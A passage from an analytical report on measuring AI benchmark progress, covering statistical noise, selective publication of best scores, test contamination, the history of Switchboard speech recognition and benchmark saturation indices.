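| Dividing compute better between model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

On these numbers, Liberman's claim about small gains is far from correct for language-model training. But the 352 figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and it depends heavily on the LSTM's measured exponent. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better training data and many small improvements could account for that factor. Even if small improvements accounted for all of it, the Transformer's share would still be 59%.

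According to the study behind the estimate of 22,000, growth in compute contributed about seven factors of ten over roughly the same period, while the Transformer contributed about two and a half. Under the power law, these logarithms convert directly into shares of the fall in log error, so compute would account for about two thirds of the fall, the Transformer for about a quarter, and all the smaller innovations together for about a tenth. Most of the progress in this period therefore probably came from larger compute budgets.

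A large innovation can also appear in the record series as gradual progress instead of a jump. In the power law, a new method can lower B, which cuts the removable error once, or raise a, which makes every later increase in compute more effective. The Transformer seems to have raised a. Its advantage over the LSTM more than quadrupled between the compute budgets of 2017 and those of 2023, and a chart would show much of that as smooth yearly progress. Something similar may have happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without this ability. This comparison may overstate the advantage of reasoning models, because companies presumably put less effort into other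 models once the new approach worked.

### If spending grows more slowly

If the yearly fall comes from many small gains in method, slower growth in spending should make little difference at first. Twelve gains of 2% each would still cut the removable error by 21.5% a year, whatever the size of the largest training run. The yearly fall would slow only if companies hired fewer researchers or cut the compute for their experiments.

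Under the power law, the rate drops as soon as newly trained models reflect the slower growth, but it would not drop to zero, because hardware keeps getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, so a company with a flat budget could still train with 50% more compute each year. The table starts from fivefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency.

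| Scenario | Compute | Efficiency | Yearly fall, a = 0.1 | Yearly fall, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 5× | 3× | 24% | 56% |
| Flat spending, methods improve as before | 1.5× | 3× | 14% | 36% |
| Flat spending, methods improve more slowly | 1.5× | 1.3× | 6% | 18% |

The last row assumes that efficiency gains themselves depend on growing budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect. They estimate that at a small fixed budget of 10^16 operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, or by a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. They also warn that limits on compute could make new methods harder to discover, because a change that matters greatly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Still, the row is pessimistic, since current budgets are far larger than 10^16 operations.

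The estimates by Ho and colleagues lead to a milder forecast. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, a rise of 0.55 units a year cuts the odds of an error by 42%. If training compute were held fixed, the remaining 0.3 units would cut them by 26%, with a range of 10% to 39%.

Companies could also respond to tighter training budgets by letting models work longer on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that extra compute at the time of use also improves results. Error might then keep falling at the old rate while growth in training compute slowed, and the small-gains explanation would appear correct even though the longer working time had kept error falling. A fair test of that explanation has to track both training compute and compute at the time of use.

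## Checking that the gains are real

An error rate can fall without real progress because of luck, because a developer chose which result to publish, or because a model had already seen the questions. Such falls can fit a curve just as well as real progress does. So far, this report has treated each record as a true measurement of the best system's ability.

### Noise in a single score

Treat the n items of a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar items. A system's error rate E on the sample then has a standard error of

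SE = √(E(1 − E) / n).

About 95% of the time, the measured error rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the error rate on the whole pool. At a 5% error rate on 10,000 items, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%. At a 50% error rate on 43 items, the size of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is 7.6 points and the interval runs from 35% to 65%.

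The formula assumes that the items are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), Anthropic's guidance on testing language models, reports that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP is therefore about as informative as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

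Some of the noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question more than once reduces this part. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, but even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### Detecting a gain of a third of a point

Suppose a new system lowers the error on the 10,000 items from 5% to 4.67%, or 33 fewer mistakes. If the two systems had taken separate tests of this size, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.218² + 0.211²), or 0.30 percentage points. The gain of 0.33 points is 1.1 times the standard error, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

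Testing both systems on the same items makes the difference between them easier to measure, because items that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. The standard error of the difference in error rates is then approximately √D / n, where D is the number of items that exactly one system gets right and n is the total number of items.

| Items that only one system gets right | Standard error of the difference | Gain in standard errors |
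|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 points | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0.14 points | 2.4 |
| 400 | 0.20 points | 1.7 |
| 920 (unrelated mistakes) | 0.30 points | 1.1 |

The gain is significant by the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors if the systems differ on fewer than about 290 items. Readers can't work out that number from the scores alone, so leaderboards would need to publish each system's answers, or at least which items it got right.

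On a small test, even a large gain can be inconclusive. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private FrontierMath problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40. In the best case for Astra, it solved the same 36 problems plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four would be a coin toss, and all four would favor the same model 12.5% of the time. Six extra problems with no losses would have been enough, since that would happen only 3.1% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold. Astra solved more of these problems, but it might not do so on another 41 like them.

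A test's power is the probability that a real gain will be statistically significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that each test in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, could detect with 80% power, the usual minimum. The paper also averaged the gains that published papers had claimed over their baselines.

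| Test set | Items | Best accuracy | Smallest gain with 80% power | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 points | 0.97 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

Of these, only QQP could reliably detect a gain of a third of a point. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. They also warned that when an underpowered test gives a significant result, the measured gain is probably too large, because a small gain can reach significance in such a test only if chance inflates it.

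As the house-number example showed, Liberman's small gains are almost impossible to confirm one at a time. But on 10,000 items, starting from 5% error, twelve gains in a year that each remove 2% of the remaining errors correct about 107 items. That is 3.7 standard errors, even if the first and last systems were tested on separate sets of items. Researchers can therefore confirm a year of progress even when they can't confirm any single step. In the ImageNet series, which has 100,000 photos, even the smallest yearly step, from 3.57% to 3.0% error, is about seven standard errors.

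### Publishing the best of many tries

The earlier example of ten equally good systems showed how the luckiest one sets a record. The same thing happens inside a company that tests k versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If the versions are equally good, and their scores have standard error σ and correlation ρ with one another, the best score will on average be too good by

bias = cₖ × σ × √(1 − ρ).

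Here cₖ is the average highest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. On the 10,000-item test, the best of 27 equally good and uncorrelated versions would have a measured error of about 4.56% instead of 5%, a drop of more than a third of a percentage point without any real improvement.

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The paper found no private variants from academic labs.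 LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the site and several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure the role of luck. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a developer who tests many versions and keeps the best one still benefits from this kind of luck.

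The critics and LMArena disagree widely about the size of the benefit. The critics' simulations give about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, while LMArena estimates about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes. If the variants' scores are uncorrelated, the formula implies that they have a standard deviation of 65, 27 or 5 points respectively. The duplicate entries had a standard error of about 11 points each, which would give the best of 27 equally good variants a bonus of a little over 20 points. A standard deviation of 65 points would have to include real differences in quality, so part of the benefit would come from choosing a better model, which LMArena considers a useful service.

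On Chatbot Arena, the lucky part of a score also fades as people vote on new questions. If a developer picks a variant after 1,000 votes and another 3,000 come in, only about a quarter of the lucky part remains. If the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the operators planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The lucky part of a score on a fixed test doesn't fade, because the test has no new questions.

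Outsiders seldom know how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same items, so 27 of them may offer no more chances of a lucky win than 5 to 19 independent ones. The calculation must use the correlation between the versions' ranking scores, which can be much lower than the correlation across all items. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all items but only 0.46 for the ranking scores. The ranking score was an equal average of a large test and a small one, and the small test, with under 9% of the items, produced about 91% of the noise. Using 0.46 instead of 0.90 in the formula above more than doubles the bias.

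The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks freely downloadable models. Of 394 leads that one model held over the model directly below it, 391 were too small to be statistically significant, even assuming that nobody had tried a second version of a model. Neighbours in a list of nearly 400 models are bound to have close scores, so this is little evidence about records set months apart. But it does mean that chance often decides which model holds the record.

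### Using one test set for years

Choosing the best of many finished systems inflates the top score by a limited amount, but the risk of inflation is greater when researchers use each score to design the next system. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and its leaderboard shows the exact score of every submission. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 random answer sheets. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, and the best is about 51.6%. They then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so the sheets now average about 50.4%. A majority vote of all 1,000 sheets scores about 60% on the test but would still score 50% on new questions.

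Researchers who keep whichever change raises the score do something similar, though far less efficiently. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that reveals less information. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of two points, nearly all the random sheets in the example would get the same reply, so the cheat could not tell which ones to reverse.

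The margin also hides small real gains until several have accumulated. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the method, the number of test items needed grows with the inverse cube of the error allowed in the leaderboard, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving that error takes eight times as many items, and a team with ten accounts raises the requirement tenfold. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can fail badly when the test set is small. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may unintentionally follow a similar rule, since they tend to build only on clear improvements.

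### New test sets for old benchmarks

Building a new test set and running old systems on it is the direct way to check whether years of reuse have spoiled a benchmark. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images in ten categories. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photos from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and had online workers select them using nearly the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the original source. They then tested models from about a decade, scored here on a single guess per photo.

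Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the new accuracy followed a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. If the later models had merely adapted to the old test images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Small changes in how they chose photos had a large effect on accuracy. When they used the photos that workers had selected most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set.

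For Liberman's rule, we need the same lines in terms of error:

CIFAR-10: new error = 3.7% + 1.69 × old error

ImageNet: new error = 9.2% + 1.11 × old error

Now put the constant-fraction curve, F + (E₀ − F) × r^t, in place of the old error. With a for the constant and b for the slope, the new error is

a + bF + b(E₀ − F) × r^t.

On the harder test, the removable error still shrinks by the same fraction each year, and only its size and the plateau have changed. Lower accuracy on that test is therefore no reason to reject a trend. However, total error falls by a smaller percentage there, even though accuracy rises by more points.

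| Test and models compared | Error on the old test | Fall | Error on the new test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from cuda-convnet to the best model | 11.5% to 1.6% | 86% | 22.5% to 4.5% | 80% |
| ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best model | 43.5% to 17.1% | 61% | 56.0% to 27.8% | 50% |

The 9.2% is not a reliable floor for error on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a transformed scale, and under that fit, error on the new test goes to zero as error on the old test does.

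The trend on an old test is unreliable if systems rank very differently on a new one, or if later gains carry over to it less than earlier ones. Suppose three successive systems have errors of 20%, 10% and 5% on the old test, and 25%, 15% and 15% on the new one. The second system's gain over the first is real, but the third's gain over the second appears only on the old test. A curve fitted to the old test would predict another halving of the error, but nobody would notice that improvement outside the benchmark.

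The photo experiment leaves open the possibility that reuse might have lowered every model's error on the old test by about the same amount, which would look just like harder new images. Competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, avoid this problem. Kaggle usually splits one test set at random, shows scores on the public part during the contest, and decides the winner on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no sign of damage from reuse. Even among the top entries, the effect on accuracy was typically below one percentage point.

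Most of the exceptions they looked into had very small test sets or a split that was not random. One had 400 public items and only 100 private ones. Deliberate tuning can also inflate public scores. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests with wide gaps, but some were chosen because they had the widest gaps, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

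At 5% error, a bonus of one percentage point would equal a fifth of the error. "Less than one percentage point" is therefore weaker reassurance than it sounds for the top scores on a mature benchmark, where error rates are low.

### Questions the model has already seen

Recht and Roelofs studied systems that mostly learned from a supplied training set. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may contain the test itself. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the items and has a true error rate of e on the rest, then

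measured error = (1 − c) × e.

If the error floor is zero, constant contamination lowers every measured error by the same proportion, so the yearly percentage decline stays the same. Growing contamination, however, looks like progress. If contamination rises from zero to 20% in two years, the measured error falls by 10.6% a year even if no system has improved. On a public test, contamination is more likely to grow than to stay constant, because discussions and solutions accumulate online and newer models train on newer text.

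Gains in school mathematics can be checked by comparing models' scores on GSM8k, a widely used set of word problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a newer set written to resemble it. The next table shows some of the largest gaps reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8k | Accuracy on GSM1k | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
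|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points | 4.1 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points | 3.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 points | 2.2 |

The first three gaps are too large to be due to luck alone, though luck probably contributes to the top entries in any list sorted by size of gap. Slightly harder new problems could explain a drop shared by all models, but not a drop that only some of them show. Uneven gaps also change the ranking. A model that scored 78% on both sets would rank below Math-Shepherd on GSM8k and above it on GSM1k. The models with these gaps were small and scored well below the best of the time, so they would not appear in a record series, and their gaps don't show that the records were inflated.

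OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had information about the solutions that was not in the task descriptions. Memorization may therefore have raised the benchmark's latest record scores to an unknown extent. On FrontierMath, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received than on those it had. Comparing results on seen and unseen problems is the most useful check, provided that the two groups are equally hard.

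A model can also gain from training on questions that only resemble those in the test. In 2025 Singh and colleagues trained several copies of one model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Exposing this kind of gain requires a different kind of test, because a new test set drawn from the same source would not reveal it.

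### From the benchmark to real use

In speech recognition, benchmark scores can be far from everyday results. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial systems on 50 recorded call-centre conversations and on two standard sets of telephone calls, Switchboard and CallHome.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
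| Best published result | 5% | 9% | – |
| System 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| System 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| System 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

The call-centre error rate is more than three times the 5%, but about half of that difference already appears when the commercial systems are tested on Switchboard. Those systems had to find the speech in long recordings and used general language models, while research systems usually receive speech already cut into segments and use a model tuned to the benchmark. The rest of the difference depends on which benchmark is used for comparison, because CallHome was almost as hard as the call-centre recordings. Error rates also varied by type of call, from 13.7% on one type of insurance call to 23.3% on telecommunications calls.

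Szymański and colleagues could not release the recordings or name the systems, so nobody can repeat the test. They also tested only one generation of systems, so their results show a gap between real-world and benchmark error at one point in time, but not whether real-world error was falling more slowly. Finding that out would require running old and new systems on the same calls.

High error rates have not disappeared since. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of how viewers react to faulty subtitles, tested several popular services on fairly clear recordings in different accents. The worst, Google Meet, had an average error rate of 31%. The researchers were looking for a service that made many mistakes, so this is not an estimate of the typical error rate. But it shows that a person using speech recognition in 2026 could get far more errors than the benchmark record.

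### The order of the checks

Start with the checks that need only published numbers, and move on to those that need new data.

1. **Noise.** Calculate the standard error of each record, allowing for groups of related items. Compare systems item by item if their answers are available. If the latest step is too small to detect, see whether the last several steps together are large enough.
2. **Selection.** Find out how many runs and versions lie behind each score. If the developer won't say, work out how many it would take to produce the gain by luck.
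3. **Contamination.** Compare scores on public and private items, or on items written before and after the model's training data ends. Check whether the gap grows from one generation of models to the next.
4. **New items from the same source.** Run several past record holders as well as the current one, and plot new error against old. Accept a drop in level, but look for changes in ranking and for later gains that fail to carry over. With enough money for only one new experiment, choose this one, since it can catch lucky records, overused test sets and memorised answers together.
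5. **Real use.** Run the same old and new systems on material from the intended application. Do this last, because a poor result is hard to interpret while any of the earlier problems could still explain it.

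## Comparing many benchmarks and telling a plateau from a pause

A single benchmark can fit Liberman's rule by chance, so the rule needs testing on many. Speech recognition is the natural place to start, because much of his general experience comes from that field.

### NIST's chart of speech recognition

NIST, which scored DARPA's evaluations, kept a chart of the best word error rates on each speech task. The best-known edition dates from 2009, and NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* still displays a version. A slide titled *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* shows the 1999 edition. The error axis is logarithmic and runs from 1% to 100%, so an error rate that fell toward zero by the same fraction each year would appear as a straight line. The error rates below are approximate readings of the 2009 chart.

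| Task | What people said | Course of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read speech | Prepared sentences, later newspaper text | Below 10% by the mid-1990s |
| Air travel | Spontaneous requests for flight information | A few per cent by the mid-1990s |
| Broadcast news | Radio and television programmes | From nearly 30% to about 10% |
| Telephone | Conversations between two people | From about half the words to under 20% |
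| Meetings | Several people talking in a room | Still above 20% in 2009, even with headset microphones |

A band near the bottom of the chart marks human transcription error, at about 2–4%, and only the easier tasks came close to it. The tasks clearly differ in difficulty, as Liberman's rule says, but the chart is weak evidence for a constant rate because most of its curves are short. Once a task became easy, the organisers tended to move on to a harder one. In the early 1990s, according to CUED's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*, a page from Cambridge University's engineering department, the best systems had an error rate of about 15% on dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary. In 1994 Cambridge's system had an error rate of 7% with an unlimited vocabulary. The error rate more than halved even though the task had become harder, so a line through the two points would understate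 the progress.

A curve can also end because testing stopped. NIST last included telephone conversations in autumn 2004, and its tests from 2005 to 2009 covered only meetings. The chart therefore has no data on telephone speech for its last five years and can't show whether systems improved on it.

### Telephone speech from 1995 to 2021

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic, such as sports or politics. Researchers have used it as a benchmark since the early 1990s, so it has the longest record in the field.

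| Date | Word error rate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | About 70% | The usual level, according to a 1995 paper |
| April 1995 | 43% | Best system in the first full evaluation |
| Autumn 1997 | 35.1% | Best system, on a second set of Switchboard calls |
| Around 2000 | 20–30% | Where progress stalled, according to Liberman |
| October 2016 | Just under 5.9% | Microsoft's first claim of human parity |
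| March 2017 | 5.5% | IBM |
| August 2017 | 5.1% | Microsoft's second claim |
| 2021 | 4.3% | IBM |

The first figure comes from a paper that Liberman quotes in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016). The next two come from ISIP, a speech-research group then at Mississippi State University. The 43% system adjusted itself to each speaker, and without that step the best error rate was 50%. In the 1997 test, the best result on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, was much worse, at 53.7%.

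Much of the work in the 1990s fits Liberman's description of small gains. ISIP lists four projects from a 1996 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. Three of them each cut the error rate by about 2% in relative terms. One improved its pronunciation model (46.4% to 45.3%), another allowed for changes in speaking style (54.8% to 53.7%), and the third used grammatical structure (46.2% to 45.4%). The fourth used neural networks to combine several kinds of acoustic information and achieved a 9% relative cut (64.9% to 59%), though it started from a higher error rate.

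Neural networks later ended the stall. Before 2010, the leading systems used mixtures of bell curves to model the sounds of speech. Huang, Baker and Reddy explain in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that researchers could replace that part with a deep neural network and keep most of the methods developed over the previous decades. In 2011 a Microsoft team reported that this change cut a basic system's error on Switchboard from 27.4% to 18.5%. Matching that cut would take about nineteen successive relative reductions of 2%.

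The stall at 20–30% is a simplification, because the best entries in NIST's 2004 evaluation, which combined several systems, were already below 20%. Still, the decline clearly sped up after 2010, whether we take that year's error rate to be 25% or 15%. At 25%, the error rate fell by 3.5% a year from 1995 to 2010 and by 20% a year from 2010 to 2017. At 15%, it fell by 7% a year and then by 14%.

In 2016 Microsoft measured how accurately professional transcribers handled the test calls that NIST had used in 2000. Their error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on the CallHome calls, and Microsoft's system did slightly better on both. IBM then had people transcribe the same calls more carefully and got 5.1% on Switchboard, so its own system, at 5.5%, was still less accurate than people. A few months later, Microsoft reported that it had cut its error rate by about 12% in a year,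 to the same 5.1% that IBM had measured for people.

These claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged, as Beaver notes, that parity on one benchmark does not mean parity everywhere, and commercial systems did much worse on the call-centre recordings described earlier. A reader of Liberman's post asked who had produced the perfect transcript if professionals get one word in seventeen wrong. The human error rate of 5–6% partly reflects disagreement with an imperfect answer key, so systems can score below it. IBM later reached 4.3%, although most of the test speakers also appear in the training data and researchers had tuned their systems on the test. When another team corrected the transcripts and the scoring rules, the lowest error rate fell to 2.3%.

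### Why the stall was stagnation

Saturation and stagnation both appear as a flat line on a chart of records. The telephone calls show the difference unusually well because researchers kept using the same test calls from 2000. Systems eventually reached an error rate of about 5% on those calls with the original transcripts as the answer key, so mistakes in the transcripts cannot have kept the rate at 20–30% a decade earlier.

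That argument relies on hindsight, but researchers had good evidence at the time. A comparison published in 1997 put human error on Switchboard at about 4%, when the best systems were at 43%. If people could transcribe these calls with 4% errors, a plateau at 20% had to be a limit of the systems. An analyst who ignored this and fitted the curve with a floor to the flat years would have estimated a floor of around 20%, and error fell far below that over the next seven years.

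Neural networks, the method that ended the stall, were also available early but unfashionable. In a comment on Language Log, Athanassios Protopapas recalls a 1996 job interview at BBN, one of the leading groups in the NIST evaluations. When he said he wanted to study neural networks for speech, the engineers almost laughed him out of the room. They don't deserve too much blame, since the networks also needed data and computing power that nobody had in 1996.

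Telephone speech lacked better methods and probably also lost researchers' interest, since NIST stopped testing it after 2004. Four checks help to tell these causes from a limit in the benchmark while a record is still flat:

- **Is the gap unusually long?** If records arrive at random, μ times a year on average, the chance of T years without one is e^(−μT). At two records a year, a gap of eighteen months has a 5% chance. A shorter gap probably needs no explanation.
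- **Is anyone still trying?** A flat record with thirty new entries a year means something different from a flat record with none.
- **How far is the record from the floor?** A careful human score or an audit of the items usually gives a better answer than the curve.
- **What do the best systems get wrong?** If experts reject the answer key on most of the remaining errors, the benchmark is near saturation. If experts confirm the key, the systems still have something to learn.

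### A thousand record series sorted by shape

The stall on Switchboard could be an exception. To see how common such stalls are, Ott and colleagues took every series of record results from the vision and language benchmarks in Papers With Code that had at least five records over at least a year. This gave them 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark may report several metrics. They stretched every series to the same length and rescaled it so that the first result was 0 and the last was 1. Between records, they carried the previous value forward. They then sorted the series into three clusters with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar curves close together.

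| Shape | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Resembles saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Resembles stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 43% may look like support for Liberman's rule, but the rescaling removes most of the information needed to test it. Let T be the time from the first result to the last. On the constant-fraction curve, the progress made by time t is E₀ − E(t) = (E₀ − F)(1 − r^t). Dividing by the total progress gives the rescaled curve:

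P(t) = (1 − r^t) / (1 − r^T)

The floor F and the starting error E₀ have both cancelled out. A benchmark that levels off at 40% error has the same rescaled curve as one that levels off at 1%. The shape depends only on r^T, the share of removable error left at the end. Halfway through the series, the curve has reached

P(T/2) = 1 / (1 + r^(T/2)).

Suppose a quarter of the removable error disappears every year, so r is 0.75.

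| Length of the series | Share of the progress made by the halfway point | What the curve looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 57% | Nearly a straight line |
| 10 years | 81% | Fast at first, then slower |
| 20 years | 95% | Early saturation |

A benchmark whose rate stayed the same would still move from the first cluster to the second as researchers added results. So neither cluster can confirm a constant fraction, and the 378 series in the second cluster are not evidence against one.

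The third cluster is more informative because a long flat stretch followed by a burst doesn't fit a constant-fraction curve. On such a curve, more than half of the progress always comes in the first half of the period, because r^(T/2) is less than 1. The cluster's pattern could be the lower part of a logistic curve, or a stall like Switchboard's. Taken at face value, about a fifth of the series contradict the constant-fraction rule.

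The true share could be smaller, because records missing from Papers With Code can make steady progress look like a flat stretch followed by a jump. The map also assigns every series to a cluster, even one that fits none of them well. Anyone repeating the analysis should keep the original error rates and dates, and fit the competing curves to each series before sorting the series.

Ott and colleagues also measure each step by dividing its gain by the total gain from the first result to the last, which can mislead readers interested in the fraction of remaining error removed each year. In the ImageNet competition, the 2012 winner made 36% of the total gain and the 2015 winner made 12%. But the 2015 winner removed 46% of the remaining error, compared with 36% in 2012. A map of these relative gains will usually make late progress look smaller than it was.

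### When the top systems can no longer be told apart

Akhtar and colleagues study saturation from a different angle. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the best attainable. If the models are indistinguishable but well short of that limit, the benchmark has stagnated. For each of 60 language-model benchmarks, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The standard error of the difference is

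SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

where m is meant to represent the number of test items. The saturation index is then

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

The index is 1 if the scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. By this measure, 15 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation and 14 had very high saturation.

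The paper sets m to the square root of the number of items, n, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test with 10,000 items.

| Value of m | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all items) | 0.34 points | 6.0 | Practically 0 |
| 100 (the paper's choice) | 3.4 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
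| 1 (ignoring test size) | 34 points | 0.06 | 0.996 |

The same scores can therefore indicate no saturation, high saturation or almost complete saturation. The two models are easy to tell apart with the full sample, but the benchmark narrowly meets the threshold for high saturation with the reduced one.

Test questions are often related, which is a good reason to use a number smaller than n. The ninefold reduction described earlier for the reading test DROP would give an m of about 1,100 here and an index of 0.02. Taking the square root shrinks the sample a hundredfold, far more than related questions alone would justify in this example.

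Akhtar and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by switching to the full number of items. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Most moved to a neighbouring category. Their index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated, and the "nearly half" figure depends heavily on a setting they chose for balance.

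The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it has no independent estimate of the best attainable score. If the top scores in the example were 60% and 58%, the index would rise to 0.92, although the best model would still get 40% of the items wrong. The index doesn't measure change over time either, so it could be high because five companies released equally good models in the same month, even if the lowest error rate was falling faster than ever.

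Of the benchmark properties in the study, age and test size had the most consistent association with saturation. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula for the saturation index depends on test size. For scores of 95% and 93%, the index is 0.92 with 500 items, 0.70 with 10,000 and 0.32 with 100,000. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but this does not show whether the task takes longer to master.

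Benchmarks with private test items were no less saturated than public ones. This is surprising, since private items should prevent models from memorising answers, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks had the same 48% chance of saturation as the whole group, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. So even if none had been, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study therefore doesn't show that private tests are useless, though its advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sensible for other reasons.

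Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer before saturating than others of similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, averaging 52 months compared with 31. Faulty items could make scores converge at an error floor, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

### ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam

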